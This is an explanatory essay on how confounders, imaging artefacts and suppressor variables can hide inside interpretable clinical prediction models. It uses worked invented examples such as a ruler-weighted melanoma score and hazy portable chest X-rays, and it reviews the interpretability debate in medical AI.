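# How hidden confounders mislead clinicians who use interpretable models

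## What makes a clinical model interpretable, and what interpretability is expected to do

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital data to estimate how likely the patient is to have or develop a disease. Some of these models are inherently interpretable, meaning that their computation, or at least its final step, is simple enough for a person to understand without a separate explanation of the output. Physicians have long used hand-made point scores of this kind. Computer scientists now derive such scores from data and build image classifiers on the same principle.

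A hypothetical score for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, gives a photograph of a mole one point for an asymmetric outline, one for several colours, one for a diameter above 6 mm, and two if a ruler lies beside the mole. Anyone can check the addition, but the ruler still counts as evidence of cancer.

Clinicians can easily spot a ruler when a score lists it as a separate item, but the same kind of signal is much harder to spot when it is hidden behind a legitimate-sounding medical variable or in an image whose features aren't listed.

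### How to read each type of model

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Write p for the probability of disease, x₁, x₂ and so on for the inputs, and b₁, b₂ and so on for their weights:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The quantity on the left is the log-odds. If an input has a weight of 1, each one-unit increase in that input adds 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of disease by about 2.7, provided the other inputs stay the same.

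A point score is the same thing with few inputs and whole-number weights. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice, a score that predicts whether police will arrest a released prisoner again within three years. An algorithm chose its five items and their points. The predicted risk rises from 11.9% at −1 points to 50% at 1 and 95.3% at 4, which matches the formula if each point adds 1 to the log-odds. Suppose the melanoma score works the same way and starts from −3. An asymmetric mole of several colours, no wider than 6 mm, then has log-odds of −1, a risk of 27%. A ruler beside the mole raises the log-odds to 1 and the risk to 73%. The whole model is open to inspection, including every step of this increase.

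A generalised additive model, or GAM, puts a curve where logistic regression has a weight:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each curve in a generalized additive model (GAM) can be plotted, so a reader can find the patient's value for each input, read off the height of the curve and add up the heights. If the curve for age is at 0 at age 40 and 1.2 at age 80, an 80-year-old's odds of the outcome are about 3.3 times those of a 40-year-old who is otherwise the same. A curve can also represent patterns that a single weight cannot, such as a risk that rises when blood pressure is either very low or very high. Here too the whole model is readable, though the reader of a GAM with forty inputs has forty plots to study.

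Decision trees work by questions. The reader starts at the root, answers a question about the patient at each fork and ends at a leaf that holds the prediction. A rule list is a tree with a single trunk, and Rudin prints one that is complete in three rules: predict a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors; otherwise predict none. The algorithm behind it searches for the list that minimises

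(share of training cases that the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ at 0.01, a further rule is added only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. A rule about rulers would easily meet this threshold if rulers were correlated with melanoma in the training photographs, because the formula includes only error and length.

All these models become harder to interpret as they grow. Rudin cites the old psychological estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Thomas Grote (2023) points out that a decision tree with enough branches can't be grasped as a whole.

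Images need a different approach because a list of a million pixel weights would be useless to a radiologist. Interpretable image models therefore use a deep neural network, which has far too many parameters for anyone to follow, to turn the pixels into a small number of quantities. They then apply simple arithmetic to those quantities.

A part-prototype model classifies an image by how closely its regions resemble prototypes, which are example patches acquired during training. The network converts each region into a list of numbers, measures how close that list is to the one for each prototype, and produces one similarity score per prototype. It then multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. A similarity of 0.9 to a malignant prototype with weight 2 adds 1.8 to the total, and a similarity of 0.3 to a benign prototype with weight −1 subtracts 0.3. The reader can check this sum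 and compare the region with the prototype, but cannot see which shared features produced the score. Grote notes that deep networks tend to rely more on texture, such as the lighting of a medical image, than on shape, such as the structure of a tumour. A radiologist might therefore see the same ragged tumour edge in two patches when their high similarity score comes from the same exposure setting.

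A concept bottleneck model first predicts named clinical concepts, such as "bone spur" and "effusion" (fluid in a joint), and then derives the diagnosis from those concepts alone. *NEURO-GUARD* (2025), a paper on a rival design, uses these two examples and lists the usual drawbacks: experts have to label the concepts in large numbers of training images, and the models often predict less well than networks without the bottleneck. Someone who sees "bone spur 0.9, effusion 0.2" and the weight on each concept can see how the model got from the concepts to the diagnosis. But the network computes the 0.9 from pixels, and the label "bone spur" doesn't guarantee that it based the score on bone.

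Grote accordingly separates strong interpretability by design, as in regressions and small trees, from a moderate form that joins deep learning to readable components. He admits that the moderate form is awkwardly close to the post-hoc explanations it is meant to replace, in which a separate method accounts for a model's output afterwards, for example with a heat map over an image. He asks whether an attention map is any more faithful when the designer builds it into the last layers than when the designer places it on top. Sokol and Vogt (2023) also call the boundary vague, and observe that "built-in interpretability" sometimes means that a model obeys constraints from its domain and sometimes that an observer finds it transparent, which depends on the observer. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that existing definitions give a designer nothing to act on. The definitions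 matter less here than how much of a model a reader can inspect, which is all of a point score but only the last step of an interpretable image model.

### Artefact, confounder and shortcut

To see how a ruler could earn two points, suppose that half of 1,000 training photographs come from a specialist clinic and half from general practices. General practitioners refer the moles that worry them, so 40% of the moles at the clinic are melanomas, compared with 4% in general practice. The clinic places a ruler beside 90% of moles, and the practices place one beside 10%. Within each setting, staff use the ruler equally often for malignant and benign moles.

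| Photographs | Melanoma | Benign | Share with melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist clinic, ruler | 180 | 270 | 40% |
| Specialist clinic, no ruler | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| General practice, ruler | 2 | 48 | 4% |
| General practice, no ruler | 18 | 432 | 4% |
| All, ruler | 182 | 318 | 36.4% |
| All, no ruler | 38 | 462 | 7.6% |

Within each place, melanoma is equally common with and without a ruler. In the pooled photographs, it is nearly five times as common with a ruler as without one. A logistic regression with the ruler as its only input would give it a weight of 1.94, which rounds to the two points in the invented score. This weight is correct for the pooled data, where rulers do predict melanoma.

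The ruler is an acquisition artefact, a trace that taking or processing an image leaves in it. Scanners, exposure settings, markers and file compression also leave such traces. The referral pattern is the confounder, a factor linked to both the model's inputs and the diagnosis through how the hospitals selected patients or gathered data, so that the inputs predict the diagnosis for a reason other than the disease. The model's use of the ruler is the shortcut, which means relying on a signal that predicts the label in the training data without reflecting the disease.

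These can occur separately in practice. If every patient passes through the same scanner, its trace is in every image and predicts nothing. A shortcut can also exist without an acquisition artefact. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, mentions models that detect a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. The drain is physically in the patient's chest, so it is not an acquisition artefact. Cropping the ruler out of every photograph would remove the artefact but not the referral pattern, which could still reach the model through the clinic's camera or lighting.

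Developers usually report a model's performance as its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of diseased patients the model flags against the share of healthy patients it flags by mistake, at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that the model ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ruler is not a feature of the skin, but its presence alone separates melanomas from benign moles with an AUC of 0.71. When we pair a random melanoma with a random benign mole from the table, only the melanoma has a ruler in 49% of pairs, and both or neither have one in 44%. The AUC is the 49% plus half of the 44%.

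Testing on new patients may not expose this fault. An internal test set consists of patients the developers held back from training, who come from the same hospitals, with the same clinics and referral habits, so the ruler's AUC is about 0.71 there too. External validation means testing on patients from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. The ruler's AUC falls to 0.5 at a hospital that measures every mole, which exposes the fault, but it stays near 0.71 at a hospital network that refers and photographs patients in the same way as the original hospitals, so the external test misses it. The radiology review notes that AUC, like sensitivity and specificity, measures how often predictions are right, not whether they rest on anything clinically valid.

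### What the model uses, and why that predicts the disease

Someone deciding whether to trust the melanoma score needs to know what the model uses and why a ruler predicts melanoma. The score sheet lists everything the model uses, but explaining the ruler requires information about referral letters and photography routines, which the sheet doesn't include.

Rudin makes this distinction herself, specifying that "explanation" in her field concerns how a model works, not how the world works. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* warns that healthcare practitioners may mistake the cause of a model's classification for a cause in the patient. The explanation applies to the world only as far as the model has learned something true about it.

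The radiology review distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, which is useful up to a point. A faithful explanation reflects the computation the model performed, and a plausible one fits what a clinician would expect. Heat maps can be plausible without being faithful, which the review considers the more worrying failure because inspection cannot reveal it. A faithful explanation of a shortcut should look implausible and so alert the clinician, as it does with the ruler.

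A dermatologist will notice the shortcut only if it looks odd. In a variant of the example, the score has no line for rulers, doctors measure only the moles that already worry them, and the database records an unmeasured mole as "not above 6 mm". The weight for diameter then reflects both the mole's size and the doctor's earlier suspicion. A dermatologist who reads "diameter above 6 mm: 2 points" sees nothing wrong, since large moles are more suspect. The explanation is faithful to the model and plausible, even though part of the two points comes from how the clinic chooses which moles to measure. Inspecting the score sheet can't reveal how large that part is, for provable reasons given next.

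Medical knowledge does not always help either. Many diseases have no known biomarkers, as Grote observes, and physiology is complicated enough that experts can struggle to say whether a relationship between two variables is causal or spurious. An unfamiliar predictor in a transparent model may therefore be a discovery or an accident of data collection.

### The dispute over interpretable models in medicine

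Rudin first argues that post-hoc explanations are not fully faithful to the models they explain. Such an explanation typically comes from a second model that approximates the original. If the approximation were perfect, it could replace the original. Because it is imperfect, it misdescribes the original in some cases, and users cannot tell in advance which ones. Even an explanation that closely matches the original's predictions can be wrong about how the original produces them. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in her data. An explanation based on race could match its predictions even though the model does not use race. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation.

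She also denies that a model must lose accuracy to be readable, at least when the inputs are meaningful and structured. She cites, among other evidence, her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to interpret results and reprocess the data brought significant gains and exposed false assumptions about how the data were generated. She therefore suggests a rule that nobody should deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

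Zech and colleagues found that their neural network for chest X-rays was picking up the word "portable" on the image, which marks the equipment and not the lungs. Rudin writes that with an interpretable model, or even an explainable one, the issue "would never have gone unnoticed". The example is weak support for interpretable models in particular, because Zech and colleagues noticed the problem with an ordinary network, and Rudin concedes that a post-hoc explanation would also have revealed it. Like the ruler, the printed word is also easy to spot, since any reader recognises it as foreign to the anatomy. The power-grid case is better evidence that reading a model can uncover faults in data, but the readers there were analysts who went back to the records repeatedly, which a clinician with a patient in the room cannot do.

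Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that post-hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of having seen inside the black box. Such explanations can also change drastically when a few pixels change, and they can obscure an inquiry into a mistake. Babic and colleagues explicitly exempt interpretable models from their main criticism, because in those models the function that gives the explanation also gives the output. They still don't recommend interpretable models for every use. For a network that recognises more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat from electrocardiograms, they would choose accuracy over understanding. They want interpretable models where a hospital has to ration something, as when predicted kidney damage decides who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, even if the models are somewhat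 less accurate. Their aim there is to make the procedure fair, not to detect confounders. For safety they look to well-designed clinical trials, which US regulators at the time seldom required of such devices.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explainability methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or protection from bias for decisions about individual patients. In the absence of suitable methods, they likewise favour testing, advocating rigorous internal and external validation as the more direct route to those goals. They caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

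Philosophers call the strong version of this view reliabilism. Alex John London argues that medicine accepts drugs whose mechanisms nobody understands once trials have shown that they work, and that it should hold prediction models to the same standard. Grote replies that the comparison fails when a model is used in a new place. A drug's effect often carries over from a trial to ordinary practice, whereas a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. He cites a system for diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many of the images from a Thai hospital with poor lighting.

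Grote's defence of interpretability by design is conditional. He thinks opacity matters when it interferes with some purpose, and in medicine the two main purposes are making sure that a model works beyond its training data and helping clinicians make good decisions with it. He expects interpretable models to serve both, partly because knowing a model's predictors helps developers find confounders. But he also says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to generalise. A model might generalise without it if developers used larger and more varied data or removed the confounding information from the data, though he doubts that either would be enough alone, because medical datasets are small and many variables can act as confounders.

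Grote's test case is a part-prototype model for mammograms that Barnett and colleagues built in 2021. Radiologists marked the margins of breast lesions pixel by pixel on some of the training images, and the training procedure penalised the model for using confounding information. Grote puts the radiologists' AUC at 0.91 and the model's about seven points lower. He notes that it was still unknown how an unconstrained network would compare, whether developers gain better control of the model, and whether clinicians make fewer diagnostic errors with it. Given these gaps, he acknowledges that his preference for interpretable models rests partly on a value judgment. He values models whose workings are known and stable over models that perform brilliantly until they go badly wrong. He also claims that interpretable models are more stable from one hospital to the next, but he offers this empirical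 claim as a promise.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) responds to critics of post-hoc explanation. It grants that such explanations only approximate what a black box does, but argues that they are still useful, though not a "silver bullet". They can improve a user's functional understanding of the system, raise the combined accuracy of clinician and model, and help a clinician justify a decision. If this is right, interpretable models have less of an advantage than Rudin claims. Both this defence and Rudin's criticism concern how well people can know what a model uses, and a better approximation of the model would not help anyone learn why rulers are associated with melanoma.

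Rudin's position still has defenders. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) proposes that interpretable models, or hybrids that secure interpretability, should be the default wherever a model guides real clinical decisions. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, calls interpretability essential for safety because black boxes fail unnoticed when they are used on a new population. This argument assumes that people would notice an interpretable model failing, which is true only if someone reads the faulty line and recognises the fault. The radiology review of August 2026 is more guarded. It counts inherently interpretable models among the tools of explainable AI, and it tells physicians to use explanations for oversight and never as proof that a prediction is correct.

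## Why a readable model can hide a confounder

Reading the melanoma score more closely would not reveal how much of the weight for diameter comes from the clinic's measuring habits. A smaller example, invented so that its numbers can be exact, shows why.

### One input and two X-ray machines

A hospital X-rays the chests of 1,000 patients to look for a lung disease. Half of them are too ill to leave their beds, so staff wheel a portable machine to them, and 60% of these patients have the disease. The other 500 walk to a fixed machine, and 10% of them have the disease. A pale haze over the lungs appears on 80% of the portable films and 20% of the fixed ones. Among patients X-rayed on the same machine, haze is equally common in the diseased and the healthy, because it comes from how the machine takes the picture.

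| Films | Diseased | Healthy | Share diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable, haze | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| Portable, clear | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Fixed, haze | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Fixed, clear | 40 | 360 | 10% |
| All, haze | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| All, clear | 100 | 400 | 20% |

The developers fit a logistic regression with haze as its only input. The odds of disease are 250 to 250, or 1, for hazy films and 100 to 400, or 0.25, for clear ones. The odds ratio is therefore 4, and the weight of haze is the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. With haze coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the whole model is

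log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.39 + 1.39 × haze

The model predicts a 50% risk of disease when a film shows haze and 20% when it doesn't. Haze is present on 71% of diseased patients' films and 38% of healthy patients' films, which gives an AUC of about 0.66. Yet among films from the same machine, haze carries no information about the disease, because the odds ratio is exactly 1.

A radiologist would probably see nothing wrong with this model. Fluid and infection both show up as pale areas over the lungs, so the weight has the expected sign and a believable size.

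A second hospital, which uses portable machines for everyone, adopts the model. 10% of its patients have the disease, but haze appears on 80% of its films, so the mean predicted risk is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%, more than four times the true rate. The AUC is 0.5, which means the model ranks patients by risk no better than chance.

### Two worlds that produce the same model

Suppose instead that the first hospital had a single machine, which never adds haze, and that the disease itself clouds the lungs. Haze then appears in 250 of the 350 diseased patients and in 250 of the 650 healthy ones, for harmless reasons such as old scars. These counts match the last two rows of the table, so a regression on haze has the same weight, 1.39, and the same constant.

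This holds for any kind of model. A training algorithm receives only the inputs and the diagnoses, so if two processes produce the same combinations of inputs and diagnoses equally often, it arrives at the same model for both, apart from sampling variation. An internal test also gives the same result for both, here an AUC of 0.66. Nobody can tell from the model and the internal test which process produced the data. The share of haze's weight that reflects disease is therefore non-identifiable, which means that different values of it fit the data equally well.

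The algebra is easiest in differences of risk. Write β for the amount by which haze raises the risk among patients X-rayed on the same machine, γ for the amount by which the portable machine raises it among patients with the same haze, and δ for the difference between hazy and clear films in the share that are portable. If the effects add up, then

risk with haze − risk without haze = β + γ × δ

The term γ × δ is the omitted-variable bias, the part of an input's apparent effect that comes from a variable the model leaves out. In the two-machine world, β is 0, γ is 50 percentage points and δ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which gives a total of 30 points. In the one-machine world, β is 30 points and there is no second term. The one-input model gives only the total, so a reader has one equation and three unknowns. Intermediate answers are also possible, because mixing patients from both worlds in any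 proportion leaves the haze-by-disease percentages unchanged.

The model performs differently in the two worlds when it is used at a new hospital. If 10% of the new hospital's patients have the disease and disease causes the haze, as in the one-machine world, the mean predicted risk is 33%, which is also far too high. But the AUC is still 0.66, and the developers can correct the predictions by lowering the constant. In the two-machine world, no constant would help at the portable-only hospital, because the model ranks its patients at random.

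### Deleting a suspect input

If the first hospital recorded which machine took each film, the developers can add this as an input, coded 1 for portable and 0 for fixed:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.20 + 2.60 × portable + 0 × haze

In a real sample, the weight on haze would be near zero, not exactly zero. If the disease had caused the haze and the machine had played no part, the weights would have been reversed, with 1.39 on haze and about 0 on the machine. Recording which machine took each film therefore lets us distinguish the two explanations.

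The new model has an AUC of 0.77, but a reviewer may well object that a diagnosis should not depend on a piece of equipment. If the developers remove the machine as an input and refit the model, the weight of haze returns to 1.39 and the AUC drops to 0.66. All of the model's remaining predictive power still comes from the machine, through haze, but the model no longer includes the one line that showed this. The lower AUC may therefore seem acceptable for a model that looks medically sensible.

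Leaving the machine in the model doesn't solve the problem either, because every patient at the portable-only hospital would get a predicted risk of 60%. It is better to include the machine when estimating the weight of haze, then leave its term out of the predictions. Here that gives everyone the same predicted risk, which is fair because haze doesn't help predict risk once the model accounts for the machine.

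The procedure relies on films that break the pattern, which in the example are 100 hazy fixed films and 100 clear portable ones. If every portable film were hazy and every fixed film clear, the two inputs would be identical, and only the sum of their weights would affect the predictions. The weights could be 2.60 on the machine and 0 on haze, the reverse, 1.30 on each, or 3.60 on the machine and −1 on haze. For any given patient, all four models would make the same prediction, but a reader would draw a different conclusion about haze from each one.

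Generalised additive models have a broader form of this problem, called concurvity, because a curve of one input can approximate another input even where a straight line cannot. If a curve of one input roughly equals a sum of curves of the others, adding a multiple of it to the first input's plot and subtracting the same amount from the other plots leaves the predictions almost unchanged. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) warns that correlated inputs make the fitted curves unstable, so their interpretation can depend on the random starting point of training. The paper also proposes penalising correlated curves as a remedy.

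Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) show in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that the data may do little to settle which input a model should use. They generated an outcome from three inputs, one of which was almost entirely the square of a fourth. A model with the correct three had a test error of 0.528. When they replaced the squared input with the fourth, the error was 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. They also point out that the penalty on correlated curves does not solve the problem, because when two inputs are identical, the penalised model chooses one arbitrarily. In the haze example, it might as easily keep haze as the machine.

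Zhang and colleagues suggest showing domain experts a collection of models that predict about equally well, instead of a single model. This would help a radiologist compare a model based on haze with one based on the machine, but only if someone had recorded which machine was used.

When a model works directly on images, recording which scanner took each one may not be enough to control for the scanner's effect. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) considers a model that adds two terms, one from a deep network that reads the image and one for recorded covariates such as the scanner. If the scanner can be predicted from the pixels, the network can absorb any share of the scanner's effect, and the data cannot determine how that effect is divided between the two terms. This problem is certain to arise in a linear model with more input features than patients,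 which is common when the features are pixels.

### When a weight on an artefact is harmless

In the examples so far, an input that looked legitimate hid the effect of the scanner. A reader can also make the opposite mistake and fault a model for using an artefact when the model is actually removing its effect.

In another invented example, a model receives two measurements from each scan, the brightness of a lesion and the brightness of the background. The scans come from two scanners used on the same mix of patients. Each scanner adds a fixed offset to the brightness of the whole image, 0 on one scanner and 4 on the other. The background's brightness equals this offset, and the lesion's brightness equals the offset plus a disease signal, which is 3 for malignant lesions and 1 for benign ones.

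Malignant lesions therefore measure 3 or 7, and benign ones 1 or 5. Lesion brightness alone puts the malignant lesion first in three of the four possible pairings, an AUC of 0.75. The background alone has an AUC of 0.5. But

lesion brightness − background brightness = disease signal

and this difference separates the two groups perfectly. The background's weight is −1, as large in size as the lesion's, so a reader could easily conclude that the model diagnoses cancer partly from the scanner. Its output is in fact the same on both scanners. A reviewer who insisted on deleting the background would lower the AUC to 0.75 and create the very dependence on the scanner that the deletion was supposed to prevent.

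A suppressor variable is an input unrelated to the outcome that receives a weight because it cancels noise in another input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a clinical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model can predict the disease more accurately from a blood pressure reading if it also uses the patient's age. Age therefore gets a weight, and a doctor who takes that weight as evidence that the disease is linked to age would be wrong.

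The weights become even less informative when a suppressor is also a confounder. Suppose the disease signal is less decisive, so that each unit of it adds 1 to the log-odds of cancer, and sicker patients go to the brighter scanner, so that each unit of offset also adds 1. If signal and offset vary independently among malignant lesions and among benign ones, the best score is signal plus offset, which is the lesion's brightness. The background then has a weight of 0, so the sheet shows no trace of the scanner, even though the model counts its offset as evidence of cancer.

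### From brain recordings to additive models

The modern warning about suppressors came from brain research, where scientists had been reading classifier weights as maps of brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses almost the same subtraction as the lesion example. One electrode picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, a second picks up only the heartbeat, and the best classifier gives them weights of 1 and −1. The paper describes a hypothetical surgeon who uses a map of such weights to decide where to cut, and who could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

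Their second example shows that the useless channel can even get the larger weight. The two conditions differ on average only in the first channel, while noise affects both channels in opposite directions. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, the second 0.04, and their best combination 0.92. To reach 0.92, the classifier must give the second channel twice the weight of the first. It cancels the noise by adding the channels, so the second channel's weight is positive, and its sign doesn't reveal that the channel is being used to cancel noise.

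Haufe and colleagues distinguish a forward model, which describes how the signal produces the measurements, from a backward model, which recovers the signal from the measurements. Classifiers are backward models, and their weights mix two tasks, amplifying the signal and cancelling the noise. For linear models the authors derive a correction that replaces each weight with an "activation pattern". For a model with a single output it is

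pattern value of input i = covariance of input i with the output ÷ variance of the output

In the lesion example, the correction assigns 1 to the lesion's brightness and 0 to the background, identifying the background as harmless because it does not vary with the output.

The pattern does not identify confounders, however. In the one-input haze model, haze varies with the output, so its pattern value is not zero. In the model that also includes the machine, haze has a weight of 0, but its pattern value is still 60% of the machine's, because haze and portable films tend to occur together. The pattern describes which inputs carry information about the diagnosis, and haze carries some. Covariances cannot show whether that information comes from the disease or from the ward round.

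*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) claims that such examples refute the accepted view that linear models are easy to interpret, and cites Rudin among those who hold it. That goes too far as a reply to Rudin, who says that an explanation concerns how a model works. Weights of 1 and −1 describe the subtraction perfectly. They mislead only a reader who takes them as facts about the patients, but a clinician looking for confounders has to read them that way.

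Haufe and colleagues turn the criticism into a formal test for methods that rate the importance of inputs. A method has the "statistical association property" if every input it rates as important is statistically associated with the outcome. Many popular post-hoc explanation methods fail this test, and so does the ordinary reading of linear models and GAMs, because a suppressor can have a large weight or a steep curve. They concede that simple models make some interpretations easier, since a model with few inputs leaves less to investigate. They also say that suppressors are widespread in real data, but they give examples rather than a count, so it is hard to know how often a clinician would encounter a large one.

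They acknowledge that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. Haze, for example, passes easily. If a model relies on a suspect feature, someone still has to find out whether the feature is confounded, a real cause or effect of the disease, or a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues say that the answer depends on the process that generated the data. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes that explanation methods do not distinguish confounders from suppressors in practice.

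For GAMs, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) propose PatternGAM in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*. It rescales each curve according to how well it predicts the outcome alone. They tried it on MIMIC-IV, a large collection of American hospital records. Their slides on the same work (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describe three inputs in a model of patient deaths. One carried no information about death but still had a curve. Another was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction. A third predicted death on its own, but the full model did not use it, just as haze goes unused once the machine is in the model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the correction to non-linear models.

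Heat maps over images are no better at separating harmful artefacts from harmless ones, according to Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a watermark to 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. The AUC was 0.92 on similar pictures but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals, so the networks had learned to use it as a shortcut. They trained other networks on pictures in which the watermark was uninformative or absent. Five explanation methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases. Its presence in a test picture accounted for more than 45% of the variation in how strongly they highlighted it, compared with at most 3% for whether it had been informative in training.

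This weakens Rudin's concession that a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the word "portable" on chest X-rays. A heat map might well have highlighted the word, but it might have done so even if the network ignored the word. The experiment used images of pets rather than patients, but researchers apply the same methods to medical images.

### Reading coefficients as effects

Epidemiologists call a closely related mistake the "Table 2 fallacy". Medical papers often print a regression's coefficients in their second results table, and readers are tempted to treat each one as the effect of its variable on the outcome. Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland popularised the term in 2013, according to the review *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*.

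A single regression adjusts every variable for all the others, but each variable needs its own set of adjustments. Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, illustrate this with blood clots in cancer patients. To estimate how much chemotherapy raises the risk of a clot, a researcher should adjust for age, sex, tumour site and tumour size, which influence both the treatment and the risk, but not for platelet count, because chemotherapy may act on clotting partly through platelets. If the assumptions behind this choice are right, the coefficient for chemotherapy estimates its effect. The coefficient for tumour size in the same regression does not estimate the total effect of tumour size, because it omits any effect a large tumour has by prompting doctors to start chemotherapy.

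*Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a methods primer for stroke researchers, says the other coefficients are not worth reporting. Coefficients are also hard to interpret when inputs overlap. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* considers regressions that include several measures of social position at once. Each coefficient reflects only what is unique to its measure, so no single coefficient captures what the measures share, which may matter most.

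The haze model with two inputs illustrates the fallacy. Its weight of 2.60 means that the odds of disease are 13.5 times as high for a portable film, but using a portable machine does not cause lung disease. In diagnosis, the mistake is usually to assume that the disease causes the finding, rather than the reverse. Many readers would take a haze weight of 1.39 to mean that the disease causes haze, though few would think that haze causes the disease.

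Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that an explanation of an AI model describes the patterns the model has learned from its data, which need not match the biology. To show the difference, they simulated 20,000 hospital patients with known causes of kidney disease. They trained a complex model on four inputs and checked it on 100,000 further patients, where it was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.80. They then used SHAP, a standard post-hoc method, to examine how the model used each input.

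The results would mislead anyone looking for causes. An insulin prescription was the strongest predictor, although insulin had no effect on the kidneys in the simulation. Diabetes caused both the prescriptions and the kidney disease, and the model had no input for diabetes. Smoking did cause kidney disease, by raising blood pressure, but it came last because the model already included blood pressure. Older age lowered the predicted risk, although in the simulation it raised the actual risk. Older age and kidney disease each put people in hospital, so among hospital patients the younger ones were more likely to be there because of their kidneys.

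A doctor who used the explanation to guide treatment might stop a patient's insulin, which would not help the kidneys and could seriously harm the patient. Carriero and colleagues stress that their conclusion also applies to models designed to be transparent, because even a fully readable model learns its patterns from the same data.

Their result for age also suggests that clinicians may not reliably catch confounders by looking for weights that contradict medical knowledge. The reversed sign was accurate for hospital patients and could improve predictions in similar hospitals. A model can therefore predict well with a surprising weight, as the pneumonia model did when it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, or fail at the next hospital with an unsurprising one, such as the weight for haze.

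### Why prediction can manage without causes

A good reply to all this is that a prediction model was never meant to list causes. Arnold and colleagues give the example of D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood once clotting has begun. It does not cause clots, but it is useful for predicting them, and a published model for cancer patients uses only D-dimer and the site of the tumour. Its developers began with twenty candidate inputs, and which ones they chose hardly matters so long as the predictions are accurate in the original data and elsewhere. On this view, nobody should even rank the inputs by importance, since the size and sign of each coefficient depend on which other inputs are in the model.

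For the haze model, the reply holds as long as the sickest patients still get the portable machine and the machine still produces haze. Half of the patients with hazy films will then have the disease, as will a fifth of those with clear films. The model's mean prediction will match the true rate of 35%, so someone who needs to estimate next month's caseload can use it without knowing what haze is.

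The condition covers the equipment as well as the patients. Suppose the original hospital buys new portable machines that never produce haze and changes nothing else. Hazy films now come only from the fixed machine, where 10% of patients have the disease, but the model gives patients with hazy films a risk of 50%. Among patients with clear films, 38% have the disease, but the model gives them a risk of 20%. The AUC falls to 0.45, slightly worse than tossing a coin, even though the patients, the disease and the doctors are the same. D-dimer is safer from such a change because clotting itself produces it, though a new laboratory test could still shift the measured values.

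Even before the hospital buys anything, the predictions are right only on average across all hazy films and across all clear films. The model predicts a 50% risk for a patient who walked to the fixed machine and has a hazy film, but the true risk for such patients is 10%. It predicts 20% for a bedridden patient with a clear portable film, when the true risk is 60%. A doctor who knew that the machine mattered could correct both predictions, but the model's sheet lists only haze as an input.

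## Risk models built on hospital records

The haze model is invented, but hospital records contain real patterns of the same kind, and readable models have revealed some of them. Looking at who noticed each pattern and what they had to know gives some idea of whether a clinician would catch the next one.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large project at several institutions compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

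Another method in the comparison learned if-then rules, and one of its rules gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors would expect the opposite, but the pattern was true of the records. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In a set of slides, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Without hospital care, asthmatic patients with pneumonia have a much higher risk of dying than average, so sending them home because of a model's low risk estimate could have harmed them.

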